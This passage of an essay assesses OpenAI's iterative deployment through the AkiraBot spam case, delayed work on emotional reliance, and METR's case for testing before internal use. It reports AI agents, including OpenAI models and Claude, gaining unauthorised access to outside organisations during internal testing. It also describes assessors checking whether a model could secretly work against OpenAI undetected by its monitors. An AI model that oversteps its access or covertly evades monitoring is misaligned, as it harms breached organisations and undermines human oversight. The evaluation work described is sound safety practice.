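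Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's full written reasoning. When the researchers hid that reasoning from the program that graded the replies, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so the disadvantage may be smaller than it looks.

There are good reasons not to rely on public data alone. The WildChat conversations came from users of OpenAI's models, so they may be less useful for predicting how other companies' models behave. They also contain only chat, and the researchers did not show that public data works for agents that edit files or use websites. Volunteers could supply these conversations only because the public already had access to a chatbot.

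Fresh data also matters because people's habits change. A developer could collect it by paying a few thousand volunteers each year to use a new model and share their conversations. That would cost far more than reading existing records, but it would expose fewer people to an untested model.

If releases make later failures easier to foresee, then the more a company has released, the less often it can truthfully say that only another release would have revealed a problem in ordinary chat. Microsoft had no archive of conversations with a similar public chatbot when it built Bing's chatbot, but by 2026 OpenAI had a huge archive and a method for using it.

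### When the same failure comes back

A lesson makes later products safer only if the developer uses it, so a repeated failure can cancel the credit for the first one. For example, OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes AkiraBot, a spam program that used a later OpenAI model to write messages promoting shady search-optimisation services. It ran for four months before the security company SentinelOne told OpenAI, which then closed the account.

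OpenAI had reported in 2022 that spam was more common than it expected, so four months is a long time to miss a campaign of this size. But one campaign does not show that the company learned nothing. If it had blocked 99 others in the same period, the public would have heard only about the one that got through. OpenAI could defend itself by publishing how many spam campaigns it stopped and how long each ran before it was caught.

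Emotional reliance is a clearer case of a lesson OpenAI was slow to use. The company published the results of its trial in spring 2025 but had no evaluation for emotional reliance until that October.

The 2026 agent incidents also look like repetition. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* lists the intrusion at Hugging Face, breaches of an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. After OpenAI discovered the first intrusion, it could learn little from another of the same kind except that its repairs had not worked.

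An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September may have happened before it knew about the Hugging Face incident, and so before it had a chance to learn from it. A reviewer should compare the date of each incident with the dates on which OpenAI discovered the first one and changed its safeguards. Only an incident after those changes shows that they failed.

### Harm before any public release

These agents caused damage without a product launch. According to ITPro, the incidents mostly came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, not from customers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's Claude had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

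METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had warned of this type of danger in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* contrasts AI with cars and toys, which companies can test before sale because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it in secret, or it might pursue goals that nobody intended.

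METR's argument complicates the case both for and against iterative deployment. Critics who favor waiting have to count the risks of keeping and using a model privately, since an unreleased model can still do harm. The worst accident might also happen during training or internal testing, so defenders cannot assume that developers will learn the necessary lessons from public use in time.

METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants companies to test models before widespread internal use, forecast future models' abilities, and monitor and secure the models they already have. It also argues that the public deserves to know about dangerous abilities in unreleased models. OpenAI's case for releasing early is partly that people need time to adapt, and this disclosure would give them some of that time. For example, if people know that a company has a program for making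 realistic fake photographs, they can become more sceptical of photographs before the program is available outside the company.

In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outsiders examine its models at this stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will work inside the company. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will concentrate on models during training and internal use. Apollo's team of six has four months to assess, among other things, whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's monitors would detect it.

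Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the same access as employees, which Altman promised in September. OpenAI decides what each assessor needs to see. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.
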